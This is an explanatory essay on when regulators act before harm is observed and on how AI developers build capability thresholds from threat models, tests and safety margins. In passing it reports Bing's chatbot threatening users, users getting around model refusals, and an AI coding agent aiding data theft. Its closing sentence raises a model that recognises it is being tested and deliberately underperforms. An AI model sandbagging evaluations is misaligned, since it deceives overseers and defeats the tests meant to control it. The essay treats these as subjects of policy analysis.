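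The rules on gene splicing are a much clearer exception. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape and spread among people. No one had fallen ill from such an experiment. After an international meeting at Asilomar, California, in 1975, NIH issued guidelines in 1976 that prohibited some experiments and assigned the others to one of four levels of physical containment, based on their possible danger.

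The NIH case contradicts the hypothesis, because NIH had an indicator based on potential, graded thresholds and required responses even though its harm model was largely conjecture. Scientists knew that some viruses cause tumors and that some bacteria live in the human gut, but they could only guess whether the combination could hurt anyone. The guidelines bound researchers with NIH funding, and other federal agencies adopted them, but compliance was voluntary for private companies. Leading researchers in the field had requested the restrictions, so NIH did not have to impose them on an unwilling profession. NIH started loosening them in 1978, as experiments and experience suggested that the risks were smaller than feared, and within a few years most of the work was exempt.

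NASA acted on a more speculative harm when it quarantined the first astronauts to return from the Moon in 1969. Biologists thought lunar microbes very unlikely but could not rule them out, and an organism that nothing on Earth was immune to might have done unlimited damage. A 21-day quarantine cost little compared with the mission. NASA repeated it for the next two landings and dropped it in 1971, after tests found no sign of life in the samples.

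## Why regulators wait for observed conditions

NASA and NIH acted on harms that had no precedent, but most regulators act after people have suffered a similar harm. Bank supervisors have often waited even when earlier warning signs had been reliable in the past. There are four main explanations: regulators can check observed conditions against past events, the law often requires evidence of risk, companies can dispute a forecast more easily than a measurement, and politicians pay most attention after a disaster.

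These causes explain why regulators wait, but they don't always justify waiting. A legislature may ignore a danger because no voter has heard of it, which doesn't excuse the delay. It may also wait because a study due next year will show whether the danger is real, which could be a good reason.

### Readings that regulators can check

A regulator who sets a threshold has to defend the number, which is easier if past cases show how often harm follows a given reading and if outsiders can repeat the measurement. A bank's leverage ratio meets both conditions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasts of AI disasters don't meet the first. In a passage quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), they call estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence meaningless because there is no past data to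 calibrate them.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned in September 2024, advises policymakers to ask how easily and how early they can measure an indicator, and whether outsiders can verify it. Verification was a problem with New York City's rule on AI hiring tools, which let employers decide for themselves whether it covered them. So few published the required audits that nobody could tell which employers were exempt and which were ignoring the rule.

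The first AI thresholds in law suggest that regulators care more about being able to check a measurement than about having a record that links it to harm. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers can estimate that figure before training starts, and the companies that run the computers may be able to confirm it. But no record links the figure to harm, and the California report describes it as a weak predictor of risk.

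A clean record can also mislead. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and that this success had contributed to safety warnings being neglected. The formula used earlier for harmless AI releases shows that nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight, so they were no reason to discount the engineers' warnings.

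So when two indicators are both available in time, regulators have good reason to prefer the one with the longer record. This does not justify waiting for a record to form, because a missing record is not evidence that the risk is low. The lack of a record also cannot fully explain the delays in banking, because supervisors already had a record for bad loans.

### The benzene decision

Sometimes an agency waits because it would lose in court if it acted sooner. The leading American example is the Supreme Court's 1980 decision on benzene, a liquid found in gasoline and used to make other chemicals. Breathing it at 20,000 parts per million (ppm) can kill within minutes, and long exposure above 25 to 40 ppm can cause fatal blood disease. Since 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, had limited average exposure over a working day to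 10 ppm.

By 1976 government researchers considered it proven that benzene causes leukemia, but the evidence came from workers who had breathed much more than 10 ppm. OSHA's general policy for carcinogens was to assume that no level was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could meet without being ruined. Under this policy, it cut the benzene limit to 1 ppm in 1978. OSHA estimated that employers would have to invest about $266 million and spend roughly $200 million more in the first year, and that about 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene as a result.

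Only one study gave any evidence of leukemia at benzene exposures below 10 ppm. Among 594 workers at Dow Chemical, three had died of the disease when the expected number was 0.2. Chance would produce three or more deaths in roughly one such group in 900, so chance is a poor explanation. But all three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals, and Dow had found no leukemia deaths among workers exposed to much more benzene.

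The Court struck down the new benzene limit by five votes to four. In the main opinion in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Stevens (1980) held that a safe workplace is not the same as a risk-free one. Before OSHA sets a standard, it must find that workers face a significant risk and that the standard would reduce it. OSHA had to show that benzene at 10 ppm more likely than not posed such a risk, and it had not tried. Under its policy, industry had to prove that benzene was safe.

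Stevens also left OSHA considerable room for uncertainty. The requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket," and OSHA did not have to wait for deaths or reach scientific certainty. It could lean toward overprotection as long as reputable scientists supported its assumptions. If a glass of chlorinated water had a one in a billion chance of causing fatal cancer, that risk would clearly be insignificant. If regularly inhaling gasoline vapor had a one in a thousand chance of killing someone, a reasonable person might well act. (Only three justices joined this part of the opinion, including the passage on the burden of proof, so it carries less authority than the rest.)

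OSHA may have had a better case than it made. An industry witness had estimated that the 10 ppm limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. If each worked for 45 years, that would be at most 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is half the one-in-a-thousand risk that Stevens thought might justify action. OSHA rejected the estimate and offered none of its own. When it adopted the 1 ppm limit again in 1987, it included a numerical estimate of the leukemia risk. The Court had therefore required an argument about how large the risk was, which OSHA could base on deaths at higher doses without observing deaths at 10 ppm.

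The test still limits regulators when evidence is thin. A US Department of Justice brief describes how OSHA applied it to cottonseed mills in 1985. Medical experts agreed that the dust had biological effects and unanimously recommended medical monitoring of the workers. But OSHA found too little evidence that the dust posed a significant risk and that lower exposure limits would substantially reduce it.

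However, the benzene decision interprets one statute. As Stevens acknowledged, Congress has sometimes required a company to prove that a substance is safe. Since 1938, for example, companies have had to show that a new drug is safe before selling it. Congress passed that law after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. A statute can also require evidence of risk without requiring that benefits exceed costs. In 1981 the US Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limits on cotton dust although OSHA had not weighed costs against benefits.

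An agency under such a statute waits because the law requires it to. Whether the wait is justified depends on the reason for the statute. Stevens worried mainly that, because workplaces contained thousands of known or suspected carcinogens, OSHA's policy would have let it impose enormous costs for little benefit. That is a sensible worry about false alarms, but it applies less to a rule that covers a handful of AI developers.

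### Forecasts are easier to dispute

The people who would pay for a response have a reason to question the evidence for it. Their objections are harder to refute before the harm happens, because there are no recorded deaths or damage to disprove them.

Oil companies had this advantage on climate change. The American Petroleum Institute, the trade group that fought the benzene limit, commissioned a 1968 report that linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. According to the California report, between 63% and 83% of the warming projections by ExxonMobil's own scientists later proved accurate, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. In 1980 the trade group published a booklet that played down the risk, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that warming could halt world economic growth.

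Casper and colleagues illustrate how similar these arguments sound across industries. They quote three claims that the evidence is too weak for action, with the subject removed, and invite readers to guess who made them. One is from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, another is from a 1990 paper against climate action, and the third is from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that the governor later vetoed.

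The similarity proves less than it seems to, because people also make this argument when it is true. In the 1970s, for example, those who doubted the dangers of gene splicing turned out to be largely right. As some commenters on the draft California report pointed out, AI companies also differ from tobacco companies in that several have published evidence against their own products.

The tobacco case also shows that companies can dispute measurements for a long time. By 1954 a study had found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Manufacturers spent the next decades funding research to keep the question open. The first federal warning on cigarette packs, in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous."

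Still, each new group of patients made the tobacco companies' denial harder to believe. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and in 1998 the largest companies agreed to a settlement that cost them at least $200 billion over the next 25 years. A forecast of a single catastrophe can't gain support from accumulating cases before the catastrophe happens, although tests and near misses can make it more credible.

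Forecasts are easy to dispute, which explains why regulators wait but doesn't justify waiting. How much a company can spend on disputing a forecast has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Regulators should discount objections from people with money at stake, but they still have to answer those objections.

### Attention after a disaster

Legislatures can deal with only a few problems at a time, and a disaster pushes one to the front. The political scientist John Kingdon studied this in the late 1970s through 247 interviews with people involved in American health and transportation policy. He argued in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* that a proposal becomes law when people recognize a problem, someone has a workable solution ready, and the political mood is favorable, all at the same time. He called such a moment a policy window and found that it usually closes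 quickly. A crisis can help open a window but rarely does so alone.

Thomas Birkland developed the idea of a focusing event in *After Disaster* (1997). A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and the public and policymakers learn about it at almost the same time. Birkland compared how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention than hurricanes did, although hurricanes were a frequent and costly problem. Birkland attributed this to the scientists and engineers who studied earthquakes and used each one to argue for safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and Congress mostly discussed relief after them.

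A proposal can wait many years before it becomes law. Congress had debated stronger rules on liability for oil spills since the mid-1970s without agreeing, and passed them in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska.

Several of the regimes described earlier fit this pattern. Congress wrote the bank capital triggers after a wave of bank failures, governments rewrote the health regulations after SARS, and the NRC required better valve instruments after Three Mile Island. But looking for the disasters behind famous rules misses the disasters that led to no new rules. The missile limits and the gene-splicing guidelines are also counterexamples, since neither followed a disaster of the kind it was meant to prevent.

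Birkland's definition partly answers this objection because an event can focus attention by revealing a danger. The foreign rocket tests that led to the missile limits did so. The gene-splicing case is harder to explain this way because the scientists asked for the rules themselves.

Public attention to a danger is not evidence of its size, either before or after a disaster. It may even lead regulators to write rules for the last disaster, as with bank indicators that suited 2008 but not 2023. Yet public attention probably explains the history of bank regulation better than a lack of data does. In 1991, when bank failures were recent, Congress ordered regulators to set early standards for asset quality and earnings. It loosened the order in 1994, when the failures were less recent. Pressure from banks could also explain the change, so the two causes are hard to separate.

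### Mueller's case for waiting

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, thinks regulators are often right to wait. In a March 2025 review for the Internet Governance Project, he objected to what the draft California report called anticipatory governance, which means intervening early in a technology's development to prevent problems that have not yet appeared.

Mueller argues that nobody knows how a transformative technology will change society until it starts to do so. People make early choices in ignorance, and those choices limit what better-informed people can do later. People can therefore usefully anticipate problems at most three or four years ahead, and beyond that they have to respond to problems as they arise. Those who think today's problems could obviously have been prevented are assuming that people in the past had knowledge and powers they lacked.

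Mueller's main example was the draft's history of the internet, which described a missed opportunity to make the network secure and cited a 1976 article about computer crime. Mueller replies that there was no public internet to secure in the mid-1970s. The network was a research project that nobody intended as a global medium, personal computers barely existed, and AT&T's Bell System still had its telephone monopoly. Regulators at the time would have guessed wrong about most of the later problems.

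Early control of the internet might also have done damage. Governments backed an official set of networking standards, OSI, but it lost to the standards engineers had developed for the internet by building things and seeing what worked. Mueller expects that under early control, telephone companies would have protected their revenue, authoritarian governments would have blocked unwanted information, and copyright owners might have stopped people from sharing files.

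Mueller also denied that AI models posed a new kind of danger. Malware, fraud and biased decisions already existed, and Mueller saw no evidence that the most advanced models had greatly changed them. Mueller therefore argued that regulators should write rules for particular uses, such as flight control, rather than for models in general. The claim about evidence no longer holds up well for hacking, as the security incident behind OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 shows. The argument about distant social effects does not depend on that claim.

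### Nuclear weapons and the early internet

The final California report, published in June 2025, takes nearly the opposite view of evidence. It counts prediction, computer modeling, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence, along with observed harm. Its simplest example is that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would cause extensive harm.

The example works for predicting the size of the harm. Before the first test in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos bet on the force of the explosion, with guesses ranging from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT. The actual figure was a little over 20,000. They knew roughly what to expect from theory, though not whether this device would work. But the example doesn't address Mueller's point about how societies use a technology. Few people in 1945 would have predicted that nobody would use a nuclear weapon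 in war for more than 80 years after that August.

The final version kept the history that Mueller attacked, including the missed opportunity to secure the internet and the claim that researchers had identified the weaknesses "decades earlier" than the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released this self-copying program to count the computers on the network, but he lost control of it and it disrupted 5% to 10% of them within a day. The working group listed a stronger emphasis on building safety into early designs among its revisions, which moved the final version further from Mueller on this point. The final version also added several paragraphs of new evidence that AI models could help novices with biological weapons. That evidence covers what models can do and includes no recorded attacks.

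Both sides are partly right about the worm. In 1970 a Pentagon task force led by the computer scientist Willis Ware concluded that the technology of the day could not secure a computer that was open to outside users. A 1972 study for the US Air Force described the type of programming error that the worm later used to break into some machines. Saying that the warnings came "decades earlier" is therefore only a mild exaggeration. However, the worm exploited faulty programs and weak passwords, not the basic design of the internet, and the task force's conclusion implies that regulators in 1970 would have had no complete remedy to require.

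The California report is also unclear about the cost of the missed opportunity. It puts the damage at "millions of dollars annually," then cites consumer losses of 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars. It doesn't estimate how much of the damage better early choices would have prevented.

The report only briefly mentions a better answer to Mueller. Developers can test an AI model in isolation and control its release, at least if they don't publish the model for anyone to download. No single organization could ever examine the early internet as a finished product and decide whether to let people use it.

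Most capability thresholds also fall within Mueller's limit of three or four years. A developer that tests whether a finished model can help with weapons only needs to judge what people could do with it soon. Mueller's argument is stronger against thresholds for AI that automates research, because the feared harm depends on a long series of social and technical changes.

### Evidence and the burden of proof

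Researchers who favor evidence-based policy disagree about what to do while the evidence is weak. In September 2024, as California was deciding on SB 1047, 17 academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They supported more research, more transparency and closer monitoring of harms, but wanted strong evidence of risk before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. In the version published by Stanford RegLab, they warn that major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

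They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible conditions, such as a particular model capability or a demonstrated harm, with suitable responses. The AI policy publication Transformer noted that this closely resembles an if-then commitment, and argued that such commitments are evidence-based because no restriction applies until tests find a dangerous capability. But those tests only provide evidence that a model has the capability, not that the capability would lead to the predicted harm.

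Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that a high standard of proof can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of it and have reasons to keep it to themselves. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put product dangers in writing, because the documents could help an opponent in court. (The reply also criticizes five authors of the 2024 statement for not disclosing ties to AI companies, which is a fair complaint but doesn't show that their argument is wrong.)

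The paper proposes separating rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. Weak evidence can be a reason to delay a ban on certain models, but not to delay rules that produce evidence, such as registering large models, reporting incidents, having outsiders assess risks and protecting whistleblowers. The paper lists 15 such measures. By February 2025, the European Union had adopted nine of them in full, while the United States, Britain and Canada had each adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

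Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report, which cites this reply and recommends several of the same measures. The two sides therefore agree on much of what governments should do first.

Some of the remaining disagreements are about facts, such as how much a model improves a novice's chance of making a weapon, whether reporting rules slow small companies down, and whether companies would reveal what they know without being forced to. Better studies could at least narrow these disagreements, as could older records of whether anyone in the 1970s knew how to secure a network.

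Other disagreements would survive even if everyone held the same beliefs about the facts. Take the invented AI release from the first section, with a possible loss of $100 billion and safeguards that cost $1 billion, so that acting is worthwhile above a 1% risk. Suppose officials agree that the risk is either 5% or 0.1% and cannot tell which. If they think there is an 18% chance that the higher figure is right, the average risk is about 1%:

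0.18 × 5% + 0.82 × 0.1% ≈ 1%.

Anyone who minimizes expected losses should therefore act once the chance of the higher figure exceeds roughly 18%. An agency that must show the risk is more likely than not above the line, as in Stevens's opinion, would need a chance above 50%. If officials put the chance at 30%, they would require safeguards under the first rule but not the second. A dispute over which rule to use would be about who bears the burden of proof, and further study of past cases could not settle it.

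The burden of proof also matters for rules that only gather information. Casper and colleagues consider the cost of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible compared with the risks. If registering a model costs $1 million, it costs a thousandth as much as the safeguards in the example. But registration alone may prevent little. If it removes only a thousandth of the risk, it is worthwhile only above the same 1% line, so its supporters need to explain how officials would use what they learn.

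OSHA's benzene rule required employers to measure exposure every three months and offer medical examinations once exposure reached 0.5 ppm, half the level at which they had to change their plants. The industry did not challenge this lower trigger in the Supreme Court. Justice Stevens suggested that OSHA could set a looser limit, require monitoring below it, and use the results to tighten the limit if workers were getting sick.

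## How AI capability thresholds are built from threat models

OSHA could have estimated the danger of benzene at 10 ppm from deaths at higher exposures, but AI developers had no deaths to work from when they began writing capability thresholds in 2023. Instead, they imagined a catastrophe and worked backwards to the skill a model would need to help cause it. Most of their policies cover a model that coaches a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon, and this case illustrates each step of the reasoning.

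### From a harm to a capability

A developer first decides which harms are serious enough to need a threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the six companies in this industry group look for harms that are severe and widespread, that could be sudden or irreversible, that a model could credibly lead to, and that would be harder to cause with existing tools. They consider economic damage severe if it reaches tens of billions of dollars. Britain's register of national risks similarly defines a catastrophe as an event that causes tens of billions of pounds in damage or more than 1,000 deaths.

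Next, analysts describe who would cause the harm and how. They can start with an attack and ask where AI would help, or start with a model's abilities and ask how someone might misuse them. They interview specialists, run tabletop exercises and study comparable past technologies. For the novice case, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, imagines an attacker with a college education and a moderate amount of time and money but no deep expertise. Few people know how to make such weapons, and few of those would want to. A model that advised as well as a human expert would give that knowledge to anyone who could use the model.

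The analysts then look for the step at which AI would make the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes four steps, and that an unaided novice has an 80% chance of managing the first, 70% for the second, 60% for the third and 2% for the fourth. The chance of completing all four is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.02 ≈ 0.7%.

If a model's advice raises the third figure from 60% to 90%, the total rises only to about 1%. If it instead raises the fourth from 2% to 30%, the total rises to about 10%. A model can therefore answer many questions about the easier steps while adding little danger.

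Finally, the developer describes the capability in writing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, quotes each company's description in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum explains what some of the companies use as a baseline.

| Company (2025 policies) | Who gets help | How much help | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Enough to "significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and use it | The situation in 2023 |
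| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" help in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Microsoft | People of medium skill, such as those with a science education | "Meaningful uplift" in developing and delivering a known threat | Tools available now, including downloadable AI models |
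| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Enough to succeed at complex chemical or biological work | Existing tools, including other companies' leading models |

If a company's baseline for each new model is whatever is already available, the danger can grow without any one model crossing the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep." Suppose each release raises the novice's chance of success by a tenth of its previous value. After 20 releases, a 0.7% chance has grown to 4.7%, although no single release added half a percentage point. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it can hold back a careful company while its rivals release similar models with fewer safeguards. In their 2025 policies, OpenAI and Anthropic each allowed themselves to relax their safeguards in that situation, provided they stayed more cautious than the rival.

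### Karnofsky's five criteria

Companies published their first thresholds without explaining how they had arrived at them. Karnofsky pointed this out in December 2024 but did not blame them, since thorough research could have taken years while the models kept improving. He tried to supply some of the missing reasoning by proposing that a good threshold meet five criteria:

1. It has a plausible threat model, so that a widely used model with the capability and no special safeguards would add to the risks society already faces.
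2. Reducing the risk to a low level could require difficult safeguards.
3. Without them, there is a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or at least a nontrivial chance of one costing more than $100 billion.
4. The description is clear enough to guide the design of tests.
5. The capability might arrive fairly soon.

(Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.)

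The second criterion is that the safeguard be hard to put in place. If a safeguard is inexpensive and quick, a developer can adopt it as soon as the danger seems at all likely, without waiting for a trigger. A trigger is useful when the safeguard is expensive or takes years to prepare. Reliable refusal of dangerous requests is one such safeguard, since users kept finding ways around the refusals of the models available in 2024.

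The damage criterion is a rough version of the expected-loss rule, and Karnofsky counts delays to useful products among the downsides of safeguards. The damage also has to stay high after people react. AI-assisted fraud might fail this test because banks could improve their fraud detection after the first incidents, before the losses became enormous.

To keep the list from becoming too speculative, Karnofsky mostly considered skills that some human experts already have. He asked what would happen if a developer could copy such an expert, who works only through a computer, and let many people use the copies. The resulting list had six candidates:

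- advising a novice on a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately funded government program develop more advanced weapons of this kind
- raising such a government's hacking ability to the level of the best intelligence services
- finding or exploiting valuable software flaws much faster
- making professional persuasion far more cost-effective
- automating AI research or dramatically speeding it up

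The evidence of possible damage varies widely among these threat models. COVID-19 cost trillions of dollars in lost output, so a biological attack could easily cause more than $100 billion in damage. The main example for the software flaws threshold was NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that cost an estimated $10 billion, and Karnofsky thought further analysis might show that threshold was unjustified. He couldn't estimate the cost of a manipulated election.

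Karnofsky and his collaborators made rough damage estimates after talking to company staff, government AI institutes and outside specialists. None of the threat models had yet led to a detailed public report. In a companion article, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI*, Karnofsky (2024) acknowledged that there were no dangerous systems of this kind to study, no cases of AI-assisted weapons attacks, and no statistics for estimating how often such attacks would happen.

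### From a capability to a test

Karnofsky's fourth criterion depends on what he calls a limit eval, the hardest test of a capability that anyone could in principle run within about a year. For the novice case, researchers would test whether a model can guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as producing a weapon. The Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s is a partial precedent. An American weapons laboratory asked new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information, to find out how easily other countries might do it.

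A limit eval is useful even if nobody runs it, because researchers can use it to decide what a simpler test should measure. A quiz, for example, should cover facts the model would need to guide the amateur through the task. A model that passes the limit eval may still be unable to help a real attacker, who would work in worse conditions. But no harder test is available, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should assume there is a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly.

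The full test can require too many participants to be practical. Suppose a developer requires safeguards once a model raises a novice's chance of completing the hardest step from 2% to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 200 people working with the model and 200 without it. They could use fewer people by testing an easier task, at which more would succeed, but they would learn less about the hardest step.

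### The margin and the safeguards

The threshold also needs a safety margin to cover what the tests miss. The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires one. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), the margin should also allow for safeguards that fail, but developers often don't include one.

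In the example, the threshold is a rise of 6 percentage points, from 2% to 8%. If better prompting and tools could double the help that testers observed, the developer should respond to an observed rise of 3 points, from 2% to 5%. But a smaller difference is harder to detect, so the trial would need nearly 600 people in each group. A developer that can't run a trial that large has to allow a wider margin.

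The last step is to attach safeguards, which for the novice case are mainly reliable refusals, monitoring of users and protection against theft of the model. In the Frontier Model Forum's description, the developer first decides whether the model has the capability, then whether it is safe enough to release or train further with the safeguards in place. The second decision depends partly on how well the safeguards work and how prepared society is, so a model can cross a capability threshold and still be released.

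The Code of Practice also requires developers who sign it to set measurable levels of risk, defined by what a model can do. At least one must be a level the model has not yet reached, so developers always have to plan at least one level ahead.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A developer could instead set a risk threshold, which states directly how much risk is too much. Risk thresholds are common in other industries. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider an annual risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

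Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Risk thresholds are more principled because they concern what people actually care about. They also help a company spend its safety budget consistently, rather than paying for expensive protection against a one-in-a-million danger while ignoring one that is a thousand times more likely. And a company that has already set an acceptable level of risk will find it harder to rationalize a higher one when a product is ready.

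The main drawback of risk thresholds is that nobody can reliably estimate the risk. A company that has to stay below a threshold also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds and use them to help choose capability thresholds, but rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions. They think governments are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

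The invented numbers show how the conversion works. Suppose a government decides that a model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance each year that a novice will make a serious attempt, with or without the model. The model may then raise the novice's chance of success by at most

0.1% / 5% = 2 percentage points,

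from about 0.7% to 2.7%. The first three steps together have a 33.6% chance, so the fourth may rise to 2.7%/33.6%, or about 8%. This gives the capability threshold used above.

The result depends heavily on how often people attempt such attacks. If the yearly chance of an attempt is 1% instead of 5%, the threshold for the fourth step rises from 8% to 32%. If the chance is 20%, the threshold falls to 3.5%. Testing the model can't show which figure is right. Anyone who says a capability threshold is in the right place has assumed a figure for this chance, even though the threshold doesn't include one.

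### Putting probabilities on the pathway

Researchers have since tried to estimate these numbers more carefully. Ziosi and colleagues review several methods from 2025. One estimates how much AI lowers an attacker's costs at each bottleneck. Another, adapted from nuclear and aerospace engineering, works forwards from a model's abilities and backwards from possible harms, as fault trees trace a reactor failure to its causes. A third estimates the probability of each step without AI, adjusts it using the model's test results and combines the adjusted estimates into an overall risk. Researchers have applied the third method to nine kinds of cyber risk.

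*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point, or node, stands for something uncertain, and arrows show which nodes influence others. Each node has a set of probabilities, and evidence about one node can change the probabilities of the others.

A very small network for the novice case might have one node for whether the model has the dangerous capability, with arrows to the results of a written quiz and a laboratory trial. Suppose the developer starts with a 20% chance that the model has the capability. A model that has it would pass the quiz 95% of the time, and a model that lacks it would pass 60% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the capability falls to 3%. If it passes, the chance rises only to

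(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 28%.

The laboratory trial is harder. Suppose a model with the capability succeeds 70% of the time and one without it succeeds 10% of the time. A success would raise the chance from 28% to about 73%. The developer can combine this probability with estimates for the other steps, instead of treating the model as safe just below a cut-off and dangerous just above it. (The calculation assumes that the tests go wrong independently. If poor prompting could spoil both, the network needs a node for that too.)

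Experts have to supply many of the probabilities. An analyst can treat an expert's opinion as equivalent to a number of observed cases, then add real cases as they come in. Suppose an expert estimates that a type of attack succeeds 10% of the time, and the analyst counts this as 2 successes in 20 attempts. If investigators later find 9 successes in 30 real attempts, the estimate becomes 11 in 50, or 22%.

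Real cases of AI-assisted hacking have begun to accumulate. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to steal data from 17 organizations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. The AI supplied expertise that the attacker lacked, a step that has no recorded case in the weapons example. A cyber threshold can therefore gradually come to rest on observed harm, whereas the weapons example still has only the expert's 20 imaginary cases.

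Jackson and colleagues also think companies focus too much on spectacular attacks, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company. They used phishing, in which criminals trick people with fake messages, as their case study because ordinary attacks could become more damaging first. Phishing has a long record, but a method that works for phishing may be much less reliable for a rare catastrophe.

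Ziosi and colleagues list other unsolved problems. There is no agreed way to add up risks as different as a cyberattack and a biological weapon, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk makes a whole model unacceptable. Precise-looking numbers can also hide a lack of knowledge, as they did in the 1975 reactor study.

### Vague words and low scores

Critics often object to words such as "meaningful" and "significantly." In the example, a model that raises a novice's chance of success from 0.7% to 1% increases it by nearly half, but only by about 0.3 percentage points. Two companies could disagree about whether that increase is meaningful, and both could say they were following their policies.

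In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues tried to measure how complete the policies are by scoring 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company defined the risk it would accept using both a probability and a severity. None gave a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often users get around a model's refusals.

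A company that copied the best provision from each of its rivals would score 54% overall, so most companies could improve without inventing anything. It would score 75% on internal governance, such as audits and clear responsibilities, but only 39% on analyzing and evaluating risk, probably in part because companies can copy governance from older industries, while methods for estimating AI risk are still new.

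The scores have several limits. Stelling and colleagues deliberately used an ambitious standard, and they graded what the policies promise rather than what companies do or how well they do it. A company could get a good mark for defining a threshold and still set it much too high. Some of the grading also relied on judgement, and SaferAI, the research group behind the study, had helped write the Emirati company G42's policy, which came third. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

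Karnofsky responds to complaints about vagueness by arguing that the realistic alternative in 2024 was no risk management at all. He compares the early policies to the first version of a software product, which a company releases with known faults and then improves. He would rather critics ask how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions. Microsoft also defends qualitative thresholds, arguing that they are more flexible while the methods are immature.

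This is a good defense of the first versions, but it depends on later ones improving, which they have not done consistently. OpenAI's 2023 draft suggested that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key hacking tasks. A later version dropped that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had become weaker without a clear justification. OpenAI did, however, add a numerical threshold for AI self-improvement. Clearer wording would also solve only part of the problem. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its announcement of the rewrite, Anthropic said that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected, partly because its tests were inconclusive.

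### Dangers that nobody listed

Even a precise threshold covers only a danger that somebody thought of. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer review five policies from 2023 to 2025 and argue that companies ignore the dangers nobody thought of. Their essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, though the series presents its authors' own views. They think a disaster on that scale is very likely if AI development continues, but say readers need not agree to see the gaps in the policies.

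Collman and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind's method, among others. It identifies the main foreseeable paths to a severe harm and then the minimum set of capabilities a model would need. They argue that there may be no single minimum set. A model might help someone make a biological weapon because it has practical knowledge of biology, can learn any skill quickly, or is very good at planning and delegating. A test for biological knowledge would miss the other two. A limit eval is less vulnerable to this objection, since researchers check whether the amateur finishes the task, however the model helps. But it can't reveal harms nobody has thought to test for.

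A test shows only the least a model can do. A safety margin allows for poor prompting but may not be enough if the model recognizes that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms.

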